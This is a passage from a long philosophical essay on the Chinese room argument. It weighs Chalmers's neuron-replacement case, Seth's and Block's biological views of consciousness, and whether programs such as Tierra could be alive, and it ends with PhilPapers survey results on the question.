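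Chalmers proposed a general test: a simulation of X is an X when being an X is an *organisational invariant*. A property is an organisational invariant if a system keeps it through every change that preserves the pattern in which its parts affect one another. Such changes include stretching the system, moving it and replacing small parts with others that respond in the same way. Digestion fails the test, because if surgeons replaced a stomach piece by piece with metal parts that affected one another in the same pattern, at some point it would stop breaking down food. Flying also fails, since an aircraft on the ground can have the same internal organisation as one in the air. Adding is an organisational invariant, so a system that simulates adding does add.

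This explains why Searle's examples seem convincing. Storms and digestion involve particular materials, such as water and food, so everyone agrees that they fail the test. But the examples don't show whether minds fail it too. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who is on Searle's side of the debate, makes this point in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He says a simulation is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is sufficient for that thing, and whether computation is sufficient for consciousness is the question in dispute. He gives the same answer to the claim that simulated rain would feel wet to someone inside the simulation, which assumes that a simulated person can feel something.

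### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

Chalmers needs a reason to think that minds pass his test. He found one in a thought experiment that Pylyshyn had used against Searle in 1980. Pylyshyn supposed that surgeons replace a person's neurons with chips, one after another, and that each chip has the same inputs and outputs as the neuron it replaces. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn said, the person will go on speaking exactly as before, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". He thought this absurd, but he didn't explain what was wrong with it. In 1995 Chalmers turned the case into an argument about experience:

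1. Suppose that chips can't support experience. Then a person whose neurons are all chips experiences nothing, although the chips affect one another just as the neurons did.
2. Between the original person and the person with only chips, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
3. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or a very small part of one, would switch off a whole mind. That is hard to believe.
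4. If it faded, someone halfway through might look at a bright red shirt and experience only a pale pink. He would still say, and apparently judge, that he saw bright red, because nothing in his brain's organisation has changed. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he experienced.
5. That is also hard to believe, so chips probably can support experience.

In a second version, surgeons build a chip copy of the part of a woman's brain that deals with colour and install it beside the original, with a switch that selects which one she uses. If the copy produced blue where the original produced red, flipping the switch would make the shirt seem to her to change colour. But she would notice nothing, because her brain would be organised the same way in both positions.

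Chalmers argues that, under our world's laws of nature, fading is much less plausible than the alternative. He doesn't claim that it is logically impossible, and neither version is a proof.

In one outcome of such an operation that Searle considered in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), a patient who is losing his sight wants to shout that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers objected that this requires a new thought, the wish to shout, without any change in how the brain functions. Pylyshyn's version suggests a better answer. If meaning depends on neurons, the patient may lose his beliefs along with his experiences. In that case he has no false belief about the shirt, and by the end he is only making noises. But halfway through, he is still partly conscious and presumably still has beliefs, and Searle would have to explain what they are.

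Seth reports Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on neurons, then the patient's experience does change, whatever he says. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Psychologists have found that people often fail to notice large changes in a scene. This finding makes slow fading easier to accept. It is less persuasive about the switch, since the woman could stare at the shirt and watch for that change while someone flipped the switch back and forth.

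The best objection is that no chip could do what Chalmers asks of it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2016 that replacing living parts with non-living ones would inevitably change how the brain works and how the person behaves. Nobody would then have a reason to expect the patient's experience to stay the same. Seth describes one of the many examples that the philosopher Rosa Cao gave in 2022. Neurons signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an impractical number of places. In another example, from Chintaluri and Vogels in 2023, some of a neuron's spikes protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals. A chip has no such chemicals, so its designers would have to make it fire as though it did.

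Chalmers can reply that he claims only what would happen *if* the chips copied the neurons exactly. The objection doesn't refute that conditional, though Seth complains that it is hard to learn about our world by imagining things that can't happen in it. But the objection does weaken the conclusion that people usually draw. Perhaps every system with the same organisation as a brain is conscious, but "the same organisation" has to include the spread of gases and the upkeep of cells. Minds would then be organisational invariants, but nothing very different from living tissue could have that organisation.

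The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the replacement story to the Chinese room. A disease is destroying a patient's neurons, and when the first one fails, surgeons install an artificial neuron beside it. Searle controls it by radio from his room. When a light comes on, he works switches and valves as a program directs, and the artificial neuron releases its chemicals on time. As more neurons fail, Searle takes over their work too, until he controls them all. The case begins close to Haugeland's demon, who did the work of a woman's synapses, and ends close to the water pipes. Searle said that the demon's host understands Chinese and that the pipes don't, so he has to say that the patient's understanding stops or fades along the way, although nobody could detect this from outside. He doesn't have to name the neuron at which it happens, just as one doesn't have to name the hair whose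 loss makes a man bald. But he does need to say what the patient is losing, and he has never identified it.

### The Chinese gym

Searle imagined one man working the taps on a system of water pipes that copies the neurons in a brain. In 1978, Ned Block had imagined the whole population of China simulating a brain. Each citizen gets a list of phone numbers and calls them whenever his own phone rings, so that the pattern of calls matches the pattern of neurons firing in someone in pain. Block doubted that the nation would be in pain. In 2002, Kurzweil considered a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain and asked how anyone could know that the crowd wasn't conscious.

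In 1990, Searle used his own example of a crowd against connectionism, the branch of AI that works with artificial neural networks. Each unit in a simple network is a switch. Copeland describes a unit with three incoming connections whose strengths, or weights, are 1, 2 and 3. When the units at the other ends are all on, it receives a total of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If the second connection is inhibitory, with a weight of −2, the total is 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The unit turns on when the total reaches its threshold, so a unit with a threshold of 4 would turn on in the first case but not the second. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs.

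In Searle's Chinese gym, men who speak only English play the parts of the units of a neural network. In Copeland's more detailed version, the men pass each other green tokens for excitatory connections and red ones for inhibitory connections, and the number of tokens matches the connection's weight. Each man has a list of whom to give tokens to, and changes the list when a trainer shouts instructions. Eventually the gym answers questions in Chinese. Searle says that nobody in it speaks Chinese, that the gym as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean, and that the same is true of the network.

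Copeland finds two inferences in this. The first goes from the men to the whole gym and repeats the part-to-whole fallacy of the original room. The second goes from the gym to the network that it simulates, and here Searle runs into trouble with his own warnings about simulation. He has always rejected arguments of this form:

- A simulates B. B can do something. Therefore A can do it too.

A real storm can soak people, and it doesn't follow that a simulated one can. But Searle's second inference has this form:

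- A simulates B. A cannot do something. Therefore B cannot do it either.

The second form is the contrapositive of the first. It swaps the conclusion with one of the premises and negates both. An argument and its contrapositive are either both valid or both invalid, so Searle can't reject the first form while relying on the second. Otherwise, he could also argue that real storms don't get anyone wet because simulated storms don't.

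Searle's best defence is that he is arguing against people who think the mind is a computation. Copeland accepts that an exact simulation of a computation is the same computation, so these people must agree that if an exact simulation doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the original. But he denies that the men passing tokens in Searle's gym could exactly simulate a network with perhaps a thousand million million connections. If a supporter of Searle stipulates that they do, Copeland answers that the story is then set in a world so unlike ours that he no longer knows what to think about the gym.

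Searle's argument doesn't need the second inference when it is applied to the networks in current AI systems. As Seth notes, conventional AI consists of digital computation, whether or not it uses neural networks. A man who did all the arithmetic of such a network by hand would be running it, not simulating it. Copeland made a similar point about the original room, where the man manipulates symbols himself rather than simulating something that does. Searle's argument against these networks therefore avoids the problem with simulation, but it still has to infer from the man's lack of understanding that the whole system lacks it too.

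### Reasons from biology

More recent writers have tried to say which features of living brains matter. Seth uses "biological naturalism" for a stronger claim than Searle's, that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His claim is also about consciousness rather than understanding. He thinks an accurate enough simulation may count as genuine intelligence, because intelligence is mostly about what a system does. So even if Seth is right, a computer could understand Chinese in the sense of being competent at it.

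Seth's first group of reasons concerns how brains differ from computers. Engineers build computers so that the same program gives the same result on different machines, and a programmer can ignore what the electrons are doing. Seth doubts that anyone can similarly separate a brain's activity from its material. He also borrows Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal" computation, which can't outlive the hardware it runs on. Keeping every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0 requires constant error correction, which uses energy. Brains use very little energy, so if they compute at all, Seth argues, their computations are probably mortal, and no one could simply run them as software on a chip.

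He mentions that some of this could be tested with existing measures of whether one level of a system is "closed", meaning that knowing the finer details wouldn't improve predictions at that level. Properly functioning computers are closed at the software level by design. If measurements found that neural activity was closed at the level of firing patterns, that would support the functionalists. If it wasn't, their account would have to include finer details.

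Seth's second group of reasons connects experience with staying alive. According to predictive processing theory, the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals don't fit. Some of these signals come from inside the body, and the brain uses its guesses about them more to keep things such as blood pressure within safe limits than to find out what is there. He thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experiences are mostly of objects in space.

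He then extends the account down to single cells with the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how things that resist disorder persist. Its central quantity can be written

F = D − ln P(s)

where P(s) is the probability of the sensory signals *s* according to the creature's model of the world, and D measures how far its current guess about their causes is from the best guess the model allows. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than −ln P(s), which measures how surprising the signals are. The creature can't calculate the surprise directly, but it can keep it low by reducing F, either by improving its guess or by acting to change the signals. Seth argues that metabolism also minimises a kind of free energy, and that the two processes may in some physical sense be the same. Cells continually rebuild themselves in this way, while a computer makes no part of itself. He acknowledges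 that the principle and the link with metabolism are both controversial.

These are real reasons, but they don't show that only living things are conscious. Programs can minimise F too, and Seth accepts that people often use predictive processing as an algorithm. He answers that in organisms it is a continuous process that depends on what they are made of. That may be true without being what makes them conscious. His account of emotion explains why experience might feel as it does to a creature with a body to look after, but not why a system without such a body would feel nothing. He also leaves open what distinguishes conscious organisms from unconscious ones, so being alive can't be sufficient for consciousness.

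Seth's commentators disagree about which part of his view to keep. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological view but thinks basing it on an ambitious form of predictive processing is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. This is the most serious problem for Seth, because a machine that shared those properties without being alive would have whatever they contribute to consciousness. The preprint *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what can be conscious.

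Functionalists have also replied. One argument in the LessWrong discussion is that anyone who accepts the free energy principle should think it more likely that language models are conscious. Training a language model does consist largely of reducing its prediction errors, but the model's survival doesn't depend on its predictions as an animal's does, and Seth considers that dependence essential. In response to the calculator example, another participant says that thinking seems computational and consciousness may resemble thinking, but admits that nobody has made a really compelling argument for this. Reichert, in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, finds no conclusive argument in Seth's article that consciousness is inherently biological, but doesn't defend functionalism either.

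In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block distinguishes a role from its realiser. Fragility is a role, that of breaking easily when struck. Its realiser is the structure that makes a thing break, which is different in a wine glass and a biscuit. The computations in a brain are also roles, and biological mechanisms realise them. Block objects that most theories of consciousness consider only the roles, when the realisers may be necessary too. A sophisticated AI system is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if the roles matter most, but a worse one if the realisers do.

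SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post on the paper, discusses the obvious reply that the realisers may also turn out to be computational. A neuron realises a step in a computation, but its own parts can also be described as computing something. Block answers that anyone who keeps analysing the parts into smaller parts will eventually reach something that isn't computational. He is probably right, but functionalists never denied that computers and brains are made of something. He still has to give a reason to think that consciousness depends on what is at that lowest level.

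### An error, a guess or a hypothesis

The charge of "biologism" is inaccurate for what Searle wrote in 1980 about Martians and artificial brains, but much fairer for what he wrote about water pipes. He had no evidence that anything in a brain besides its organisation produces understanding, and he couldn't say what that might be. His claim about the pipes may be true, but he presented a guess as obvious.

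The claim that consciousness requires biology is now a serious hypothesis, because Seth and Block have proposed mechanisms that researchers can study. Expert opinion is too divided to settle it. According to Eric Schwitzgebel's 2026 draft *AI and Consciousness*, 25 per cent of 582 AI researchers surveyed in 2024 expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent expected it by 2100, while Seth, Godfrey-Smith and Block are among the sceptics. The Chinese room doesn't support the hypothesis, since the operator has a human brain and still doesn't understand the Chinese.

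Research could show how much of a neuron's chemistry an artificial part would have to copy for a brain to work normally with it. If the part must copy nearly all of the chemistry, silicon minds will be unlikely in practice, whichever philosophical view is right. If it can copy very little, surgeons might one day replace large parts of a brain with chips, and the patients would say that nothing had changed. Chalmers would take this as strong evidence that their experience had survived, but Searle would reply that the chips would make them say so even if it had not.

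## Whether the argument works against artificial life

Some computer scientists claim that a sufficiently sophisticated computer simulation of a life form is itself a life form. This thesis, which Anderson and Copeland (2002) call strong artificial life in *Artificial Life and the Chinese Room Argument*, closely resembles strong AI. A bacterium is alive but presumably doesn't understand or feel anything, so if Searle's reasoning worked against a simulated bacterium, it would have to work without relying on facts about minds.

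Two other kinds of research are also called artificial life. Many researchers only use computers to study living things. Elliott Sober points out in *Learning from functionalism* (2010, first published in 1992) that population geneticists have done this since the 1960s. This work doesn't imply that the computer is alive, just as calculating how a bridge will behave under stress doesn't imply that the computer is a bridge. Other researchers hope to build organisms out of chemicals or machinery. If a chemist assembled a working cell from simple molecules, the cell would be artificial, but it wouldn't be a simulation, so Searle's argument about programs wouldn't apply to it.

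Writers use different labels for claims about artificial life. Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, uses "Strong A-life" for any attempt to create organisms with the help of computers, including chemical creatures in a test tube. He uses "Computer-Generated Life" for the narrower claim that programming a computer in the right way is enough to create an organism. Anderson and Copeland's "strong artificial life" is close to this narrower claim.

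In 1986, Christopher Langton, one of the founders of artificial life, stated the ambition to build computer models so much like living things that they would "become examples of life themselves". He later argued that any definition of life broad enough to cover all known organisms will also cover certain computer processes, so we will have to count those processes as alive.

### Tierra

The best-known candidates for artificial life are the programs in Tierra, a system written by the tropical botanist Thomas Ray. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* explains the system by analogy with organic life. Organisms use energy to organise matter, and Ray's programs use processor time to organise computer memory.

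1. Ray starts with a single program, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long. When the computer runs it, it copies itself into an empty stretch of memory. The computer then runs the copy as well.
2. A "time slicer" shares out processor time among the programs.
3. Now and then a bit in memory flips at random from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so some copies differ from their parents.
4. A "reaper" deletes the oldest programs and those that make the most errors. Without it, Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger, the creatures would live forever and leave no room for others to be born.

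A program becomes common by making more copies than its rivals in the time and space available, without anyone scoring the programs or picking winners. Shorter programs have an advantage because more of them fit into the same memory. Some became shorter by losing their copying instructions, and survived as parasites by using a neighbour's. Hosts immune to the parasites then appeared. Ray (1995) also lists parasites of parasites, social behaviour and cheating among the things that developed from the one ancestor.

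Ray considered a system alive if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden 1998) reports that he described a later version of Tierra, which spread across a network of computers, as an experiment in creating new forms of life.

### Running Tierra by hand

Suppose Searle's operator takes over from Ray's computer. He has a large sheet of squared paper and a rulebook in English. One row of eighty squares has a number in each square, and the rulebook tells him how to act on each number, for instance by copying the contents of one square into another. He takes the rows in turn, not knowing that anyone calls them organisms, and sometimes throws dice to decide whether to alter a square. When the paper is full, he rubs out the oldest rows.

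This thought experiment improves on the original in one way, because Hofstadter's complaint about scale doesn't apply, since the ancestor in Tierra is small. Copying it takes at least eighty steps plus some bookkeeping, so a patient person could finish one birth in a day or two, but would need far longer to see parasites evolve.

Anderson and Copeland had often heard the suggestion that the Chinese room refutes strong artificial life, but knew of no detailed attempt to make the argument. They made one themselves to show "once and for all" that the Chinese room proves nothing about artificial life. The version below is a reconstruction from Searle's original, not Anderson and Copeland's own wording.

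1. If strong artificial life is true, there is a program such that running it brings something to life.
2. The operator could run that program without bringing anything to life.
3. Therefore strong artificial life is false.

This argument is valid, but its soundness depends on the second premise. In the Chinese Room, the operator's ignorance of Chinese was evidence for the corresponding premise, though only about him. It is hard to find similar evidence for artificial life.

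Searle could check whether running the program taught him Chinese because he knew none beforehand. The same test can't show whether running Tierra brings its operator to life, because he is already alive. We could replace him with something lifeless, such as a machine that moves a pencil, but that machine would be a computer, and whether a computer can produce life was the original question.

The operator is no better placed than a visitor looking over his shoulder to judge whether anything on the paper is alive. People usually know whether they understand a language, and Searle's story depends on that knowledge. Harnad calls this "Searle's periscope": by becoming the system, Searle can look for a mental state that nobody could observe from outside. Life isn't hidden in that way. A man can carry a tapeworm for years without noticing it, and having a cold gives him no special authority on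 whether viruses are alive. Bedau (1992), in *Philosophical Aspects of Artificial Life*, thinks the Chinese room has no evident analogue for artificial life, because life need not involve subjectivity or self-consciousness.

The inference from part to whole is also weaker here than in the Chinese Room. A cell consists of molecules, none of which is alive, so a component's lifelessness is no evidence that the system is lifeless. Langton wrote that computers themselves would not be alive, but would support "informational universes" in which populations of informational molecules interact. So his claim included the counterpart of the Virtual Mind Reply from the start.

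Memorising the rulebook doesn't help the argument either. In the original debate, Searle needed the principle that if the man can't understand Chinese, no part of him can, and Copeland had to invent a kidnapping to cast doubt on it. The equivalent principle for life has an ordinary counterexample, since a corpse is not alive but many of the bacteria in it are. So even if the operator's body as a whole didn't gain a second life when he memorised Tierra, the programs in his memory might still be alive.

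Anderson and Copeland are therefore right about the room argument. They add that strong artificial life may face powerful philosophical objections, but that Searle's is not one of them.

### The furnace that isn't hot

Anderson and Copeland cite Harnad's 1993 paper as making the suggestion. Harnad defends the room argument there and also rejects strong artificial life, but he rejects it for a different reason.

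Harnad begins by contrasting life with mind. Even with a true and complete physical description of the kind of system that has a mind, one could still wonder why such a system has experiences, instead of merely behaving as if it had them. Harnad says no similar question remains once we have such a description of the kind of system that is alive. Asking whether something that fits the description is really alive would be like asking whether the planets really move as the correct theory says they do, or only behave exactly as if they did. He thinks people once believed in a vital force because they tacitly imagined living things as having minds, and that without this assumption, life is no more mysterious than the rest of chemistry.

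In a pub in Flanders, Langton once asked Harnad to imagine a computer that simulated all the conditions on Earth when life began, along with the right evolutionary mechanisms. The simulation might produce simulated fish, mammals and people, and eventually a simulated Langton and Harnad having the same conversation. Langton asked how Harnad could doubt that the virtual life was real if every property of the real biosphere had a counterpart in the virtual one.

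Harnad accepts everything in the story up to the conclusion. He answers that the computer contains a description of a biosphere, and that a description, however detailed, is not the thing it describes. A simulation of the solar system can predict where every planet will be, but it contains no planets. He calls such a simulation a "symbolic oracle", something people can consult about the real system. By the same reasoning, a virtual furnace is not hot and a virtual organism is not alive.

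His two claims are compatible. Even if a complete description settles whether something is alive, a simulation that matches it in every detail need not be alive, because the description is not true of the computer. A complete description of a mouse includes its warmth and its weight of about twenty grams. A computer simulating the mouse has symbols for both, but it contains no warm, twenty-gram object.

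Harnad's argument about life doesn't depend on the operator in the Chinese room. He uses Searle's periscope to argue that a simulated mind doesn't think, because thinking can't be observed from outside. He doesn't need it for the simulated furnace, since anyone can check for heat by putting a hand near the computer. For life, he relies only on the claim that it is a physical phenomenon like heat or motion. One can reject the Chinese room argument completely and still accept his argument about life, so Anderson and Copeland's verdict on the room doesn't refute it.

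Harnad allows that people might one day make living things from materials radically different from those in natural organisms. He rules out only life that consists of symbols and depends on somebody's interpretation.

This works well against the virtual biosphere, where simulated molecules stand for real ones. It is less clear that it works against Tierra, because Ray's programs don't stand for bacteria or anything else. Describing heat doesn't produce heat, but when the ancestor copies itself, the computer ends up with two stretches of memory in the same state where it had one, whether or not anyone is looking. The programs have a causal structure that doesn't depend on interpretation, like the two-bit counter, which had four states in a ring before anybody labelled them.

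Harnad could grant this and say that only the copying is real, while people read the organism into it. He may be right, but he can't show it by distinguishing an object from its description, because Tierra isn't a description of some absent object. He needs a view about what life requires besides copying, variation and competition.

### What is supposed to be alive?

Deciding whether Tierra's creatures are alive requires knowing what they are, and Olson thinks that believers in computer-generated life have never made this clear. The moving image on a monitor is only a picture on glass. Olson considers four things that someone might mean by "that" when they point at the image and say "That is alive".

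An artificial organism in a computer could be a pattern of information. A program is such a pattern, because many disks can hold copies of it, just as many libraries can hold copies of the same novel. But Olson objects that patterns don't do anything. A living thing grows, takes in material and dies, whereas corrupting one copy of a program leaves the program unchanged. He says calling a program alive is like calling the species *Elephas maximus* alive instead of the individual elephants in India.

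His second argument is that an elephant also conforms to very complicated patterns, so if patterns could be alive, there would be an informational elephant as well as the five-ton physical one. The physical elephant is certainly alive, so we should also expect a living physical thing for each living pattern in a computer.

The organism might then be a piece of the hardware. Olson describes it as a spidery object made of bits of metal and silicon, with a size and a mass, that one could see by opening the case. It could move only by taking in or giving up parts of the computer, so it would resemble a plant more than an animal. When the program stopped, the organism would die and leave a "wiry corpse". Though this is strange, Olson thinks it is the most defensible option. Chemical activity unites lifeless atoms into a bacterium, and perhaps electrical activity of similar complexity could unite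 some of a computer's atoms into an organism.

A third answer is that the organism is the activity itself, an electrical process. But an elephant's metabolism is also a very complex process. If such processes were living things, there would be two living elephants wherever we thought there was one, the animal and its metabolism. There is no elephant metabolism without an elephant, so Olson again expects a living process in a computer to be accompanied by a living object.

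The last possibility is that the creatures inhabit a world of their own. Steen Rasmussen, another researcher in artificial life, wrote in 1992 that an artificial organism would perceive a reality as real to it as ours is to us, perhaps with different physics. Olson compares this to believing that Tolkien created a planet with real goblins on it when he wrote *The Hobbit*. A program does fill in far more detail than a novel, since it produces a definite result from any starting point, whereas Conan Doyle's stories give us no way to work out what Sherlock Holmes would have done in a case Doyle never imagined. But Olson replies that adding detail to a description doesn't make it true of anything. If programmers really created worlds, so might novelists, and creating life would be nothing special.

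Olson concludes in his abstract that the claim amounts to saying that programming a computer can bring bits of its hardware to life. He doesn't claim to have shown that this is absurd.

The case of the operator makes his question harder to answer. If the operator runs the program on paper, the candidate for a living object would be a row of pencil marks. The operator changes these marks, which don't act on one another. If a circuit in a computer is alive because its parts act on one another as the parts of a cell do, the pencil marks probably aren't alive. The same program would then produce life in one medium and not in another. Ray's networked creatures raise a similar difficulty because they move between computers. Silicon can't travel down a cable, so if the organism is a piece of hardware, each move has to be a death followed by the birth of a copy.

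Some defenders still attribute the life to the hardware. In 1994, Brian Keeley argued that Blip World, an imaginary descendant of Tierra, behaves like a biological system because of its physical properties and not its computational ones, since a computer is a physical machine and not a Platonic object. This is a sensible reply to Harnad, because a machine is more than a set of uninterpreted symbols. But if physical properties are responsible for the life, then the program isn't sufficient by itself, and a different machine could run it without anything being alive. Harnad made the same point about a computer that understands Chinese because of its silicon.

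### Form and matter

Langton would instead say that the material makes no difference, because he thinks life is a property of how matter is organised. Bedau finds this kind of functionalism attractive. Living things take part in processes such as metabolism, reproduction and evolution, and it seems not to matter which material carries these out, as long as their form stays the same. Organisms with no carbon chemistry may exist elsewhere in the universe.

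It is plausible that life can exist in many materials, but this supports strong artificial life less than it seems to, because life might still not be possible in every machine that runs the right program. A heart, for example, can be made of plastic and metal, but a computer model of a heart pumps no blood.

Bedau's own examples suggest how to distinguish simulations that are the real thing from those that are not. A simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, but a program that simulates jazz improvisation seems to produce real jazz, and a theorem-proving program seems to produce real proofs. On Chalmers's test, described earlier, a simulation is the real thing only if what it simulates depends entirely on organisation. Reproduction and natural selection look like the proofs, since Tierra contains real copies that displace one another. Digestion looks more like the hurricane. A living thing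 does both kinds of thing, so asking whether "life" can be simulated fails to distinguish them.

The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee argued in 1989 that improving a simulation does not make it a realisation. A simulation only has to give correct information about a thing, while a realisation has to do the thing itself. This is why greater detail didn't help Langton's virtual biosphere. In *The Physics of Symbols*, Pattee later grouped Tierra with models of life that ignore elementary physical laws altogether.

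Bedau calls Pattee a sceptic, but Olson lists him among those who gave strong artificial life at least guarded support, because of a passage in the 1989 paper. In that passage, Pattee considers treating the computer's symbols as an environment. He asks why we should restrict life to non-symbolic environments when we don't restrict it to the Earth. Olson admits that Pattee raises this as a possibility without endorsing it. The idea also supports the distinction between Tierra and the virtual biosphere. If memory is the environment, a program that competes for memory is not simulating competition for something else.

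### Whether life needs a metabolism

Margaret Boden, who objected to looking for understanding inside the brain, has a more direct argument against strong artificial life. Most of what living things are usually said to do, such as reproduce and evolve, can be described abstractly, but metabolism is the obvious exception. Boden distinguishes three meanings of "metabolism".

| What metabolism requires | Tierra's programs | Grey Walter's robots | A bacterium |
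|---|---|---|---|
| A dependence on energy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An individual supply of energy, which the creature uses up by acting | Simulated at most | Yes | Yes |
| Using energy and matter to build and maintain its own body | No | No | Yes |

Langton's and Ray's creatures easily meet the weakest requirement, which is to depend on a supply of energy, since they need electricity and cease to exist without it. But a candle flame meets it too, so the requirement is too weak to be interesting.

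The robots in the table are Elmer and Elsie, two mechanical "tortoises" that the scientist Grey Walter built around 1950. They moved about the floor on battery power and stopped occasionally to recharge. They used real energy, whereas many later programs only store a number that rises when a simulated animal eats and falls when it fights.

Boden thinks biologists mean something stronger than either of these. An organism constantly uses energy to make its own molecules and to keep itself distinct from its surroundings. Because energy isn't always available when needed, organisms also store it and convert it from one form to another. By this definition, neither Tierra nor the tortoises qualify. Ray's programs copy themselves, but they don't make or repair the memory chips that hold them.

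She tests her view on *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game that models metabolism in some detail. Its furry inhabitants, the norns, begin with about 1,000 simulated neurons, and their bodies run on 255 simulated chemicals. They learn which foods are safe, respond to simple words and pass on genes when they breed, and players sometimes mourn them when they die. Steve Grand, the main designer, regarded them as primitive forms of life. Boden replies that a norn contains no actual glucose and therefore has no actual metabolism. Harnad's furnace example fits here, because the chemicals in the game do stand for something that isn't there.

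A harder case comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They held that life is *autopoiesis*, or self-making, in which a system's own activity continually produces its parts and boundary. In 1977, Milan Zeleny wrote a program that shows how a cell might do this.

- A catalyst turns two units of nearby raw material into a link.
- Links join up into chains, and a chain can close into a ring, which acts as a membrane.
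- Raw material can pass through the ring, but the catalyst and any loose links are trapped inside.
- Links sometimes break down. Loose links from inside then join the ends and repair the gap.

In this program the simulated cell makes and repairs its own boundary, unlike Tierra's programs. Yet neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela thought it was alive, because they required the self-making to happen in physical space. A functionalist will object that if the relations between the parts are what matters, and the program has those relations, this requirement looks like an extra condition whose only effect is to exclude computers.

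Boden considers a similar objection, that metabolism might be a feature of the life we know and not of life as such. She answers that biology has strengthened the ordinary belief that metabolism is essential, and that the only reason to drop this belief is a prior commitment to functionalism. Relying on that commitment would beg the question. Any material body tends to fall apart, so one that lasts and stays active has to keep rebuilding itself.

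This shows that physical organisms need a metabolism, but it doesn't quite show that everything alive needs one, because believers in strong artificial life deny that all organisms have bodies of that kind. Langton argued that biologists can't easily tell what is essential to life from what is an accident of history, because all known life on Earth shares a common ancestry and so gives them only one example. He hoped artificial life would supply more. But Tierra counts as another example only if it is alive, so it can't be used to decide whether metabolism is essential. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (Rennard, 2004) describes the reliance on a single case as part of a deadlock over the concept of life, and says computationalism remains "a matter of faith".

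Ray's own criterion has difficulties too. A mule is alive but usually can't reproduce, and a single lion doesn't evolve. If evolution is essential to life, the basic living thing is a population rather than an animal, which Boden finds contrary to how people use the word "life". Requiring only that a living thing belong to a species that has evolved avoids this problem, but then whether a mule is alive depends partly on facts outside the mule.

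Biologists can leave this unsettled because they rarely need a definition of life. Bedau observes in *What is Life?* that people easily recognise a cat, a carrot or a germ as alive, although biologists have no precise account of what life is. *Life, "Artificial Life," and Scientific Explanation* asks what the concept of life adds to biology beyond the various signs of life. If it adds nothing, part of the dispute over Tierra is about a word. Once someone had listed everything Ray's programs do and fail to do, there might be nothing left to discover. Harnad likewise claims that life involves no further fact. In the Chinese room, by contrast, people who agree about everything the system does still think there is something left to find out.

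Boden has the better case on the ordinary meaning of "alive", since everything people literally call alive either maintains its own body or comes from something that does. Her case is weaker against a biologist who proposes to extend the word for theoretical reasons. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, judged that nobody had produced a convincing living system inside a computer, but that there were no hard arguments that life could not be modelled as a computational process.

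### Replicators that nobody wrote

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor himself, so a critic could say that he had put in its most lifelike feature, self-replication, by hand. Rasmussen had wanted self-replication to arise spontaneously from a "soup" of machine instructions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported in *Computational Life* (2024) that it can.

Experimenters filled a computer's memory with short programs consisting of random symbols. At each step the computer picked two, joined them end to end and ran the result, which could overwrite any part of itself. It then separated the two halves and put them back. Hardly anything happened at first, but in many runs a program eventually appeared that copied itself over its partner, and its descendants spread through the memory. The experimenters had set no goal and rewarded nothing. Replicators arose even without random mutations, because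 the programs altered one another. In one very simple programming language, however, replicators were possible but none appeared.

The paper's main claim is about how replication can begin, which it treats as a step from "pre-life" dynamics towards life. Agüera y Arcas goes further in other writing, arguing that life is computational by nature.

The complaint about Ray's ancestor doesn't apply to this experiment. Boden considers self-organisation the central feature of life. She means order that arises from within a system instead of being imposed by a designer, and these programs come closer to that than Tierra did. They come no closer to having a metabolism, because they rearrange the contents of a memory that they neither build nor repair. If Searle's operator ran the experiment on paper, he might find the same row of symbols all over the sheet one day. He wouldn't have planned it, but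 that wouldn't settle whether the rows were alive.

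## Why the argument persuades

Most professional philosophers agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers around the world on a hundred questions, including "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). They put this question to a random sixth of the participants and made it optional for the rest. Of the 1,031 who answered, 67 per cent accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand" and 18 per cent "understands". *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post, breaks the answers down by specialism.

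| Group | Number | Understands (%) | Doesn't understand (%) | Question too unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers surveyed | 1,031 | 18 | 67 | 6 |
| Specialists in computing and information | 18 | 22 | 56 | 17 |
| Philosophers at about 100 leading departments | 381 | 18 | 66 | 6 |
| Specialists in mind, same departments | 91 | 15 | 70 | 8 |
| Specialists in cognitive science, same departments | 44 | 34 | 50 | 7 |

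The specialists in cognitive science stand out, though their 34 per cent is only fifteen of 44 people. They also stand out in the larger sample, where, among those who chose one of the two answers, 40 per cent of the specialists in cognitive science chose "understands", against 19 per cent of everyone else. Studying cognitive science may make people more willing to credit a program with understanding, or people who are already willing may be more likely to study it. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

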